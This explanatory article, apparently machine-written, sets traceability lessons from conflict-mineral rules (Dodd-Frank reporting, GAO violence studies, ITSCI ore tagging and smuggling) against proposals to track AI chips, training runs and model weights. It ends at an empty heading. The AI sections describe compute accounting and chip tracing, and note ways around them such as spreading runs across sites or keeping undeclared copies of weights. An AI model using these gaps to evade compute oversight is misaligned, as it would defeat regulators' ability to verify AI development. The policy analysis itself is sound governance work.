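# What Supply Chain Traceability Rules Teach About Tracking AI Chips, Training Runs and Model Weights

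## What does a traceability rule require, and where can it fail?

Traceability means being able to establish from records where an item came from, who has held it and where it is now. Governments require some form of it for food, medicines, minerals and batteries, for reasons ranging from recalling contaminated batches to keeping money from armed groups. AI oversight researchers have proposed similar records for the chips that train AI models and for the training itself. How well the older rules have worked is some guide to whether the new ones could work.

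*The Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (2025), which the International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote jointly with the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, found several definitions of traceability but no single agreed one. The definitions all cover four facts about a product: its origin, the places it passed through, the firms that owned or handled it, and what processing did to it. Whoever does the tracing must also be able to back up those facts, usually with documents.

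Chain of custody is narrower. It is the unbroken record of who held an item at each step. People often swap the two terms, but ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, keeps them apart. A custody record is a means to traceability, and one that lists every holder but omits the mine gives only part of it. Provenance is the origin of an item. For an AI model, that means the data, the training run and any earlier models from which it came. (IEA and OECD use the word more broadly, for the whole history of ownership and location.)

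Serialization means giving every unit its own number, so that an inspector can tell two identical units apart. GS1, the organisation behind the barcodes on shop goods, compares three ways of numbering cases of jam in its *Global Traceability Standard* (2017). A maker can put the same number on every case of that type, add a batch number, or number each case separately. Only the last option gives an unambiguous path, because a numbered case can be in just one place at a time. With the other two, GS1 says, an investigator can only estimate who held a particular case. Numbering each case requires more bookkeeping and more expensive labels.

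An item can be traceable and still carry risks. A company can trace a mineral to a particular mine and know nothing about the conditions there. Companies find and reduce such risks through due diligence, the checks they make on their suppliers or customers. Traceability is also separate from disclosure, since a company can trace all its inputs without publishing the results.

### Disclosure, track-and-trace and licensing

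A disclosure rule makes a company report what it learned about its supply chain. The best-known example is the US conflict minerals rule, which covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. Such rules encourage companies to trace their supplies but don't prescribe a method, and a company that reports a problem can generally keep buying.

Track-and-trace rules require each holder to record every transfer of a unit or batch in a form that the next holder or a regulator can use. The United States has such rules for packages of prescription medicine. Since 2023, Colombia has required mineral producers and traders to enter their sales on a government platform.

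Licensing requires permission before a transfer happens, as US export controls on AI chips do. But a licence only authorises one transfer, so a regulator who wants to know where the goods are a year later also needs some form of tracing.

Real laws mix these. The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods linked to China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and importers who want an exception must document the supply chain from raw material to finished product. The Act doesn't require tracing in general, but the IEA and OECD credit its enforcement with standardising traceability across the solar industry. They also see signs that it has delayed large volumes of imports, some of which may have had no connection to forced labour.

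Laws also differ in what proof they accept. IEA and OECD grade them on three levels, from lowest to highest: proof of intention (codes of conduct, statements from suppliers), proof of transaction (custody records from the mine onwards) and proof of origin (scientific tests on the material itself). The French and German supply chain laws are at the lowest level, and China's rare earth regulations are at the highest.

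### The four links

Each of these regimes works only if the first entry is true, the identifier stays with the item, each holder records the handover, and someone checks the record against the item itself.

If a trader registers a sack of ore from an illegal mine as the output of a licensed one, the ore's recorded origin will be wrong even if every later clerk does honest work. Better software does not help much with this. Blockchain, a shared ledger designed to make later tampering difficult, protects an entry after someone has made it, and IEA and OECD say bluntly that it offers no certainty about the quality of the information entered.

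Keeping an identifier with its item depends partly on the physical label. Printed codes are cheap but get damaged, and a label that comes off one sack can be put on another. It also depends on recording which items are packed inside which containers. GS1 describes a warehouse that packs cases onto a pallet and a driver who loads the pallet onto a truck. Anyone who can locate the truck can then locate the cases, provided that both the warehouse and the driver recorded these links. If someone repacks the pallet without updating the record, the pallet's number will still be linked to cases that are no longer on it.

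GS1 asks firms to record who, what, where, when and why at each event, including handovers, and expects every firm to be able to name at least its direct supplier and direct customer. This is hard because nobody plans the whole route in advance. Two units that leave a factory together may end up on different continents, and the manufacturer will typically not know how either got there.

Small error rates also compound. Suppose each holder records a handover correctly 98% of the time, and that mistakes at different handovers are independent of each other. The share of items whose record is still intact after ten handovers is then

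0.98^10 ≈ 0.82,

or about 82%. Ten is high but not far-fetched: some companies report supply chains of up to ten tiers. To keep 99% of items intact over the same distance, each handover would have to go right about 99.9% of the time. The independence assumption does matter. If the same troublesome 2% of items went wrong at every step, 98% would come through intact, and if no item ever failed twice, 80% would. So 82% is near the pessimistic end for honest mistakes.

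Smugglers make this problem worse. They can look for the one depot where nobody scans, rather than passing through handovers at random, and clerical errors can conceal their thefts. Clerical error alone would leave roughly 1,830 out of 10,000 items with a broken record. If smugglers had diverted another 50, an inspector who chased every gap would find fewer than three thefts per hundred leads, so a missing entry would be very weak evidence of theft.

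The last link is the check, the only one that can correct failures in the others. ISO defines an inspection as an examination of an object, and an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively. "Verification" can rest on either, but it can also rest on a review of documents. A shipment can therefore pass verification without anyone opening the crate, in which case the reviewer has established only that one set of papers agrees with another.

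### Chokepoints, and what melting does to identity

An average car has about 30,000 component parts and some 50 raw materials, so a carmaker can question a few smelters but cannot realistically question every mine. The OECD expects manufacturers to identify the chokepoints in their supply chains, meaning the stages that nearly all supply passes through and few firms control. These are typically smelters and refiners. The OECD explains that audits take place at smelters because they are few, handle large volumes and have good information about the mines and traders upstream.

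Unfortunately, the smelter is also where individual items can no longer be tracked, because the furnace mixes ore from many sources and the tags stay outside. Chemical fingerprinting, which identifies a deposit from traces in the material, also has trouble here because smelting changes those traces. Lithium and neodymium are partial exceptions. MaDiTraCe, a research project funded by the European Union, found that their isotopic signatures persisted through processing and manufacturing, though only under laboratory conditions and not yet at a practical cost.

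ISO's five chain-of-custody models differ mainly in how much mixing they allow. An "identity preserved" system keeps material from a single source separate throughout the supply chain. A segregated system allows mixing only among approved sources. Controlled blending allows unapproved material as long as the proportion in the output is known. In a "book and claim" system, the paperwork need not follow the physical goods at all, as with green electricity credits.

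The remaining model, mass balance, matters most in practice. For example, a smelter that takes in 30 tonnes of metal from approved mines and 70 tonnes from elsewhere may, ignoring losses, sell 30 tonnes of its output as approved. The totals match, but a given ingot may contain more or less than its share of approved metal, or possibly none. ISO has given the method its own standard, *Chain of custody* (2026), part 2.

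Mass balance was also the most widely used model in the two agencies' survey of late 2025 and early 2026, which covered more than 80 companies by the IEA's count. Fewer than 30% of the smelters reported preserving identity, according to OECD's *Understanding responsible business conduct and traceability*. End-to-end tracing was largely absent. Although 93% of respondents collected the country of origin, roughly half of those with a traceability system used it for less than 60% of their mineral input. The companies reported these figures themselves, so true coverage could well be lower.

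Whether any of this is a problem depends on the purpose of the tracing. With mass balance, a buyer can learn how much approved material entered the system, which is enough to steer money towards better mines. But a regulator who wants to recall a faulty batch or find a diverted shipment needs to know which ingot came from where, and mass balance can't provide that.

### Chips, training runs and weights

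A traceability rule could cover three things in AI development: chips, training runs and model weights. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and developers link thousands of them together in data centres. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights from data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, abbreviated FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times the figure for its predecessor GPT-2. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy and run the model.

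The reason to trace chips is to know who can train the most capable models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty, and would start by locating the chips. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. According to Belfield, many steps in it have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear export rules cover have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Chips also suit the older methods better than ore does, because nobody melts them down between the factory and the data centre, and a serial number can in principle last as long as the chip.

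*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls for the ability to halt large training runs worldwide. This ability would rest on traceability, on licensing and export controls, and on limits built into the hardware, and the paper argues that the scheme is liable to collapse if any one of the three is missing. The paper openly argues for a pause and takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so the two papers are closer to one argument than to two independent ones.

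Training runs need tracing because a developer could declare a run falsely or not at all. Belfield is concerned about undeclared runs. To detect them, large data centres would report their usage and, in time, inspectors would check those reports. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting": a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This resembles mass balance more than serialization because it reconciles totals. Scher and Thiergart also propose confirming that the model an evaluator tests is the one the developer deploys.

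All of this assumes that large training runs need large, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield says the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms became far more efficient or if developers could spread a run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading runs out, and see this as a further reason to track chips instead of buildings. But they accept that inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also say that most of the methods they survey, with the main exception of physical inspection, need years of research before anyone could use them.

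The purpose of tracing weights would be to warn people about faulty models. Developers routinely make new models from old ones, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. If the original turns out to have a dangerous fault, the models made from it may share it, and their users may not know where their model came from. Manufacturers of physical goods solve this problem with recalls. In GS1's example, a company follows a bad batch downstream to every point where someone scanned it, and withdraws only those goods. The AI proposals offer less. None of the traceability measures that Al Ramiah and colleagues list follows a model after training. The measures are monitoring of key materials, a global register of computing power, checks on customers, and custody records for chips.

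Weights also lack the property that GS1's case for serialization depends on, which is that an item can be in only one place at a time. If a numbered box of pills turns up in two places, one of the boxes is a fake or one of the records is wrong. But two identical copies of a weights file can both be genuine, so every declared handover of a model could be recorded correctly while an undeclared copy runs on someone else's server.

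## Did reporting on conflict minerals reduce violence in Congo?

Reporting probably did not reduce violence. US companies have filed reports on conflict minerals since 2014, and nobody has shown convincingly that the reports made the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) safer. Several studies found that violence became more common around gold mines after Congress passed the law requiring the reports. But many buyers had left the region before any company filed, so these studies measure the effect of a boycott at least as much as the effect of reporting.

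The law is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Congress also ordered its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to assess whether the resulting rule promoted peace. GAO's final assessment, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), concluded that the rule had not. The regulator in charge of the rule disputed much of the analysis.

### What companies have to file

The law covers tantalum, tin and tungsten (the "3Ts") and gold. Tantalum goes into capacitors for phones and computers, tin into solder, tungsten into cutting tools, and gold into electronics and jewellery. Armed groups in the eastern DRC make money from all four, for example by charging miners to enter a mine. Congress hoped public reports would lead companies to avoid minerals from such mines, and that the lost income would pressure armed groups to stop fighting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which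 regulates companies listed on US stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in August 2012, and the first filings were due in June 2014.

A company first checks whether any of the four minerals is necessary to its products. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the minerals came from the DRC or a bordering country. The SEC doesn't prescribe a method, but the inquiry must be reasonably designed and done in good faith. Most companies send their suppliers a questionnaire. A company with no reason to suspect that its minerals came from those countries, or whose metal came from scrap, only has to say so on a short yearly form. Any other company must do due diligence on the source and chain of custody of its minerals, nearly always by following the OECD's guidance. If it still has reason to suspect that they came from the region, it must also file a longer conflict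 minerals report.

Originally, companies also had to name on their websites any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court ruled in April 2014 that compelling this statement violated the constitutional right to free speech, but it left most of the rule in place. After the final judgment in April 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the country-of-origin part and left out their due diligence. This guidance doesn't bind the commission, and the staff describe it as temporary, but it was still in effect in 2024.

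Some industry representatives told GAO that companies read the guidance as a sign that the SEC would not punish anyone. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, but the decline began before 2017, and mergers and delistings may explain part of it. An estimated 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 still did due diligence. One explanation GAO heard is that companies fear losing business if they stop.

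### Buyers left before the first report was due

President Joseph Kabila of the DRC banned informal mining in the eastern provinces of Maniema, North Kivu and South Kivu from September 2010 to March 2011. Then, in 2011, two industry coalitions announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not show their minerals weren't funding the conflict. Their members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying from the country.

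Companies found it easier to stop buying minerals from the DRC than to trace them. According to *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018), the country supplied about 15% of the world's tantalum ore and only a tiny fraction of its tin, tungsten and gold, so companies had plenty of other sources. Chinese buyers kept purchasing Congolese tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T), but at a very large discount. Official 3T exports dropped sharply between 2010 and 2012. These figures miss smuggling, but satellite images also showed deforestation slowing around 3T mines and not around gold mines, which suggests that 3T mining did slow down.

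Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, explained how this could increase violence, using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". A militia that controls a tin mine for years has a reason to let people keep working, because it lives off taxing them. If the buyers disappear, the militia loses that income and may rob nearby villages or fight another group for a mine that still pays. Gold mines still paid, because gold is easy to smuggle and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the US rule doesn't reach. The 3T ores are harder to smuggle because they are bulky and come mixed with waste rock that only a smelter can remove.

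Parker and Vadheim used records of 659 mines and of local conflict from 2004 to 2012 to compare territories affected by the law and the mining ban with other territories, before and after July 2010. In the affected territories, the probability of armed groups looting civilians rose by at least 143%. Battles became more likely in territories with gold.

Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. The larger sample helps because the first surveyors may have reached mainly the more accessible mines. For a territory with the average number of gold mines, the law increased the incidence of battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the averages before 2010. Looting occurred in only about 4% of the monthly observations, so a 51% rise is probably no more than about two percentage points. The 51% and the earlier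 143% measure different things and come from different sets of mines, so the lower figure doesn't show that the harm faded.

### GAO's regressions

GAO kept the same basic design and extended it to December 2022. It divided the eastern DRC into 90 territories and cities and recorded whether each had at least one battle, explosion or attack on civilians in each month from July 2004. The events came from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit database that draws on news reports, NGOs and local observers. GAO treated a territory as targeted if Kabila had banned mining there or if it contained a mine within the conflict zones on a 2011 State Department map.

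Leaving out most of the controls, the model is

P(violence) = β1·T + β2·T·G + β3·T·M + territory effect + month effect,

where T is 1 for a targeted territory after July 2010 and 0 otherwise, G is its number of informal gold mines, and M is its number of informal 3T mines. The territory effect absorbs whatever stays constant in one place, such as terrain. The month effect absorbs whatever affects the whole region at once, such as an election. GAO also controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and violence in neighbouring territories.

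The estimate for β1 was positive but not statistically significant, and β3 was close to zero, so there was no sign that the rule had reduced violence, either in targeted territories generally or in those with 3T mines. The gold coefficient, β2, was significant, at roughly 0.0013 per mine. A targeted territory with gold had about 75 gold mines on average, which adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of violence in a given month. That chance was 14.3% before the law, so the relative increase was 69% (95% confidence interval: 43% to 95%). For battles alone, it was 102%.

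GAO checked the gold result in several ways. From 2018 on, a local project called the Kivu Security Tracker was ACLED's only source for a quarter or more of each year's violent events, so an apparent rise in violence could have reflected better counting. Removing those events barely changed the estimate. The estimate grew when GAO used only mines that surveyors had visited before 2011, and it remained statistically significant with data ending in 2016. The battle result was less robust, and was no longer significant at the usual threshold when GAO allowed each territory its own trend.

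When GAO grouped territories by how many mines they had, the increase in violence was concentrated in the quarter with the most gold mines, at about 31 percentage points. It was small and not statistically significant in the others. The averages may therefore reflect a serious problem in a few places rather than a moderate one everywhere. Violence fell in the territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines, by about 18 and 14 points, so it is too simple to say there was no effect around 3T mines. (A passage in GAO's appendix calls these changes increases, but the coefficients are negative and the main text calls them reductions.)

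The evidence that total violence rose is weaker. In GAO's main count model, targeted territories had 2.5 times the rate of violent events they would otherwise have had. With data ending in 2016, the estimate fell to about 1.4 times and was no longer statistically significant. GAO staff told the SEC that a "spread" of violence meant a similar amount over a larger area.

I'd put little weight on the map that GAO prints to illustrate the spread.

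The map compares 2010 with 2022. In GAO's list, 14 of the 39 territories with informal gold mines had violent events in 2010, and 30 did in 2022. The regressions are much better evidence than this comparison, because the number also more than doubled among the 51 territories without gold, from 9 to 21, and because 2010 had fewer battles than any other year since 2004.

GAO used a method called synthetic control to estimate the rule's effect on violence in eight neighbouring countries. It compared each neighbour over the five years after July 2010 with a weighted blend of other poor countries that had resembled it before then in violence, income, ethnic mix and dependence on natural resources. To see how large a difference in violence could arise by chance, GAO repeated the exercise for countries the law did not cover. It scored each country by how much worse the blend's predictions became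 after July 2010. The Central African Republic had the highest score of any neighbour, at 32, but eight countries the law did not cover scored higher, including Myanmar at 1,473. GAO concluded that the rule had probably not changed violence in the neighbouring countries, but the scores varied so widely that the test could have detected only a very large effect.

### The SEC's objections

SEC staff argued that GAO had blamed the wrong cause, because GAO's model starts in July 2010, when Congress passed the Act, but companies disclosed nothing until 2014. GAO replied that companies and governments had begun reacting as soon as the Act passed, and that the Act had already fixed the main features of the rule. That is a fair reason to start in 2010, but the estimates therefore include four years without filings and can't isolate the filings' effect.

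The staff's more serious complaint was about causation. The law applied to all of the eastern DRC, so there is no unaffected territory for comparison. The month effects also can't account for shocks that hit only some territories, and the SEC listed many of these, including the mining ban and the 2012–2013 rebellion by the armed group M23. Violence might have grown even more without the law.

GAO answered that it had compared more affected places with less affected ones, as earlier peer-reviewed studies had. If fighting spilled over into the comparison territories, the true increase would be larger than its estimate. GAO treated the mining ban and the boycott as responses to the Act, so it counted them as part of the Act's effect.

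This argument is convincing for the boycott but less so for the ban. Stoop and colleagues say the ban surprised everyone, and they cite scholars who think the government's real aim was to bring unlicensed miners under control. If those scholars are right, GAO attributes some of Kabila's actions to a US law when he had other reasons for them. But the ban lasted only six months, so it probably doesn't explain much of the violence a decade later.

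The M23 rebellion is a poor explanation for the gold result. The SEC itself says the violence of 2012 and 2013 seemed to centre on the city of Goma, and the GAO lists no gold mines there or in nearby Nyiragongo and Rutshuru. The rebellion could have inflated the general estimate for targeted territories, but it would not obviously have made violence rise with the number of gold mines.

GAO's monthly figures do give some support to another SEC concern, about local shocks. GAO says the two groups of territories followed generally similar trends before the Act. But in the first half of 2010, the comparison territories averaged about 0.44 violent events a month, compared with 0.21 in the targeted ones. In the second half, the comparison territories averaged less than 0.06. Part of the relative increase in violence in targeted territories right after the Act therefore came from a sudden drop in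 the comparison territories. That drop covers a short part of an 18-year series and probably doesn't overturn the gold result.

The two agencies also disagreed about the data. The SEC suggested that the law had drawn attention to mining areas, so observers recorded violence they would previously have missed. GAO pointed to a survey of Congolese villagers. Their memories closely matched ACLED for 2008 and 2009, but for 2010 and 2011 ACLED recorded less conflict than they remembered. This is some evidence against the SEC's suggestion, though it covers only the first two years after the law.

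In response to the criticism, GAO replaced many of its causal claims with the word "association". But a heading in the published report still says the rule "likely contributed" to spreading violence.

### A study that found less conflict

The SEC also complained that GAO had left out an important result from *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov, Han and colleagues, 2024). After filings began in 2014, the average number of conflicts in the mining regions of the DRC and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. The paper also reports higher demand for metal from certified smelters, as one would expect if the filings had changed how companies buy.

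GAO said it left the 35% out because the figure doesn't separate the DRC from its neighbours and the analysis has no data from before the Act. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*, also object that the analysis, which uses data from 2010 to 2019 and a start date of 2014, compares two periods that both came after the law.

Suppose, for illustration, that an index of conflict in a mining region stood at 100 before the Act, rose to 150 when the buyers left, and fell to 98 once companies had found certified suppliers. A study that began in 2010 would correctly report a fall of about 35%, while one that included the earlier years would correctly report almost no improvement on the level before the Act. Baik and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of the filings, and GAO comes closer to measuring the effect of the whole law.

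The results for individual minerals are more consistent than the headlines suggest. Even the study most favourable to the rule, by Baik and colleagues, found that within the DRC conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of 3T mines but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. For the 3Ts, the estimated effect depends on the start date and the statistical model, and a modest improvement after 2014 is quite possible.

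The agreement on gold is still weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would provide. Parker and Vadheim, Stoop and colleagues, and GAO all used ACLED conflict data, the same survey of mines and a July 2010 start date. Rockmore and colleagues have the newest estimates, and they also found a spread of violence around gold and no measurable effect around the 3Ts. But their paper is closer to a restatement of GAO's work than to an independent confirmation, because it uses essentially the same model and period, and its acknowledgements thank the official who led the GAO report.

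### What the filings contain

GAO also examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023, so its estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. After the country-of-origin inquiry, 63% of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from, up from 49% in 2015. The increase came from companies concluding that their minerals *might* have come from the DRC or one of its nine neighbours (47%, up from 29%). This is progress, but it is still far less specific than identifying a mine.

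Due diligence usually left companies unsure whether their minerals came from the region. Of the companies that did it, an estimated 62% could not tell, and 33% said the minerals might have come from there. None could rule the region out. The share that could not tell was 53% the year before, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023), so there is no sign of improvement, although the difference is within the margin of error.

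Only 15% of the companies said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. Some may well have had clean supply chains. But researchers who visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the 3T sites. Given that much interference, the unanimous answer probably partly reflects which companies choose to report a conclusion.

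The gaps have mostly mundane causes. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers spread over many tiers. Some suppliers don't answer the questionnaire, and others answer for everything they sell instead of just the parts the customer bought. Electronic components can pass back and forth between the same factories several times. Smelters know more, but they regard their source countries as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all their members.

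Still, the rule changed how companies behave. Industry representatives told GAO that it had made companies learn about their supply chains and put pressure on smelters, and 42 companies volunteered information on cobalt, which the rule doesn't cover. The State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had reduced the presence of armed groups around 3T mines, but that conflict had not decreased around gold mines. This is compatible with GAO's finding of no overall fall in violence, because a militia that leaves a mine can keep fighting elsewhere.

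An armed group can also find other income. M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing into Uganda. Other groups have sold charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, or charged travellers at roadblocks. Experts told GAO that minerals help to sustain the conflict but are not its main cause, and that they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much. Even if perfect filings had let buyers identify which mines to avoid, they would not have resolved disputes over land or stopped Rwanda from supporting M23.

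### The EU regulation and the US rule in 2026

The European Union adopted its own regulation in May 2017, and it took full effect in January 2021. It covers the same four minerals but applies to importers of ores and metals, who are closer to the smelter than phone makers are. These importers must identify and reduce risks in their supply chains, in line with OECD standards. The regulation covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere, so importers can't avoid its requirements just by not buying from Congo.

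None of the violence studies above estimates the regulation's effect. The SEC listed it among the events that might have distorted GAO's results, but the regulation can't have caused an increase that already appears in data ending in 2016. Its effect will be hard to measure because M23 resumed fighting in November 2021, within a year of the regulation taking full effect. A local organisation that supplied data to ACLED also stopped reporting in 2023, and GAO considered that year's data too different from earlier years' data to use.

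A leaked draft order of February 2017 would have suspended the US rule for two years, but the rule remains in place. In June 2024, a review of it was on the SEC's long-term agenda, meaning that staff expected no action within a year. GAO's legal duty to evaluate the rule ended with its 2024 report. Rockmore and colleagues still described the yearly filing as a requirement in April 2026. Meanwhile, the war has worsened. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025) reported that thousands of people had died in the first months of 2025.

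## How did smuggled minerals enter tagged and certified supply chains?

Smugglers carried ore from mines outside the tagging scheme to places inside it, where the ore received genuine tags that recorded a false origin, so they rarely needed to forge anything. Tin, tantalum and tungsten from eastern Congo were often tagged in Rwanda. Gold smugglers didn't need tags, because buyers across the border accepted untagged gold.

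### Who weighs, who tags and who pays

The best-known tagging scheme in the region is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI). Two industry associations, one for tin and one for tantalum and niobium, launched it in 2009, according to Mongabay's *Scheme to stop conflict minerals fails to end child labor in DRC* (2022). It covers cassiterite (tin ore), coltan (tantalum ore) and wolframite (tungsten ore), but not gold.

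Miners bring their ore to a weighing point at or near the pit. A government mining agent weighs each bag, seals it with a numbered tag, and writes the number, weight and mine in a logbook. Traders take the bags to an exporter, who opens them, cleans the ore and blends it into larger lots. Agents put a second set of tags on these lots and record which original tags the new ones replace. ITSCI supplies the tags, collects the logbook data and sends its own staff to make spot checks. When it finds a problem, it opens an "incident" and follows up with companies and officials.

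Exporters fund much of ITSCI's work through a levy on each tonne. Global Witness, which investigates and campaigns on the trade in natural resources, argued that this gives ITSCI a reason to tag as much ore as possible. ITSCI (2022) replied that it runs at cost and carries any surplus or deficit into the following years. But even a scheme that makes no profit has to tag ore to collect the levy.

A tag is attached to a bag, so it doesn't prove where the ore inside came from. Someone can bring ore from a militia's pit to a registered mine before the weighing, or an agent can take spare tags to a trading centre and use them on whatever ore arrives there. Smuggled ore can also be added at the exporter's yard, where the bags are open and ore is already being blended.

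ITSCI's main defence is to ration the tags. Agents in Rwanda get a new supply every two weeks, and the number depends on how much ore each mine could plausibly produce, according to ITSCI (2026). This limits how much ore can enter the system under a mine's name, but it doesn't show where the ore came from. If ITSCI considers 10 tonnes a month plausible for a mine that produces only 6, a smuggler can add 4 tonnes a month from elsewhere without making the records look odd.

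The check is only as good as the estimate of what the mine can produce. Some Rwandan exporters defended their volumes without any geological assessment by a third party, although industry standards require one, as the UN Group of Experts' *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025) noted. (The Group consists of investigators who monitor sanctions on Congo for the Security Council.)

Rationing also works badly when several schemes issue tags. If each scheme tracks only its own tags, a mine with a capacity of 10 tonnes can get tags for 20 by using two schemes. In 2025, ITSCI stopped supplying tags to several Rwandan companies that had started using more than one scheme, until they agreed on controls.

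### The "laundromat" dispute

Global Witness' investigation *The ITSCI laundromat* (April 2022) estimated that about 90% of the ore ITSCI tagged in one major mining area of South Kivu in early 2021, and about 80% in another, came from illicit sources. The group repeated these figures in *ITSCI is Unwilling to Address Failures of its Due Diligence Scheme* (2022).

Global Witness compared the tonnage that agents had tagged with what the approved mines nearby could have produced. ITSCI objected that around the trading centre of Nzibira, Global Witness had counted only about 7 mines with a "green" rating from government inspectors, while the ore came from about 25 mines in ITSCI's programme. If all 25 produced the same amount, Global Witness's method would count 72% of the ore as illicit even if none of it had been smuggled. ITSCI added that inspectors hadn't visited some of the mines for a year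 or more, and that all the ratings had expired.

The objection is a good one, and the percentages are a better measure of how much ore came from mines without a current approval than of how much came from militias. But that doesn't show that the tagging was sound. ITSCI's own staff had recorded cases of agents tagging ore of unknown origin. Of the 1,325 incidents that ITSCI reported for 2021, 876 concerned the chain of custody, such as misused tags or implausible volumes, and 120 concerned armed groups. In 14 of the armed-group incidents, the group directly affected the mineral business. ITSCI presents the incidents as proof that its monitoring works. They also suggest that there were many problems to find, given that 120 permanent field staff were covering about 2,500 sites.

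The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body whose programme audits smelters, had accepted ITSCI as a source of evidence for those audits. By the end of October 2022, the *RMI Upstream Mechanism Recognition Update* (2022) no longer listed ITSCI. Smelters could still buy ITSCI-tagged ore, but they had to do extra checks of their own, as Bizcommunity's *Responsible Minerals Initiative cuts ITSCI from approved traceability list* explained.

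In July 2024, the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) refused to recognise ITSCI for at least another year. *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence* gives three reasons: ITSCI had not accepted all of RMI's terms, it had given only limited answers about how it was handling the escalating war, and its independent assessment of 2022 had involved no visits to high-risk mines in Congo. ITSCI (2024) responded that the OECD's method doesn't require a visit to every country or location. Even if that is right, an assessor who doesn't visit the riskiest mines can judge little beyond the scheme's procedures.

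By June 2026, RMI was winding up its recognition programme, according to ITSCI. RMI's smelter audits continue, and in October 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025) recognised them as equivalent to the due diligence that the EU's conflict minerals regulation requires. But the audit standards carry a disclaimer that a pass does not mean the smelter's material is conflict-free.

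### Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, in North Kivu's Masisi territory, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23 increased its control over the roads there in late 2023 and captured the mines in April 2024. ITSCI suspended tagging in Masisi in two steps, in December 2023 and May 2024, which made the ore ineligible for legal trade.

That was the correct response under the scheme's rules, but it didn't stop the ore from being sold. UN investigators found that in 2024 M23 fraudulently exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan to Rwanda, where it mixed with local production. They called this the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chains on record, according to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025).

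M23 earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing about 120 tonnes of Rubaya's coltan, according to Swissinfo. Other evidence makes this figure plausible. M23 officials told visiting reporters that traders paid a 15% tax on the value of the coltan they bought, according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. One Rwandan exporter's 150 tonnes in 2024 were worth $6.6 million, or $44 a kilogram, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*. At that price, 15% of the value of 120 tonnes is $792,000. The match is partly luck, since traders in Rubaya pay less than the export price.

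*Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (allAfrica, 2026) describes a year-long Global Witness investigation that followed the smuggling route. Motorbikes and cars take the coltan towards Goma, and traders must prove to M23 fighters at checkpoints on the way that they have paid the tax. Smugglers used to cross the border at night through thinly guarded areas, but after M23 took Goma in January 2025, they could use the city's main crossing.

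In the last week of March 2025, nine trucks and three smaller vehicles carried Rubaya minerals over that crossing. The UN Group of Experts assumed 20 tonnes per truck and 5 per smaller vehicle, for a total of 195 tonnes. At that rate, a year's smuggling would come to about 10,100 tonnes, slightly more than all the tin, tantalum and tungsten ore that Rwanda officially exported in 2024, so the week was probably exceptional or the loads were lighter than assumed.

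M23 also looted more than 500 tonnes of ore from exporters' warehouses, some of it already tagged. Videos show fighters pulling the tags off, much as smugglers have removed labels from AI servers. ITSCI immediately cancelled the tag numbers so nobody could reuse them. But the ore was worth just as much without tags, and once mixed with local production in Rwanda, it could be sold as Rwandan.

### Counting what Rwanda exports

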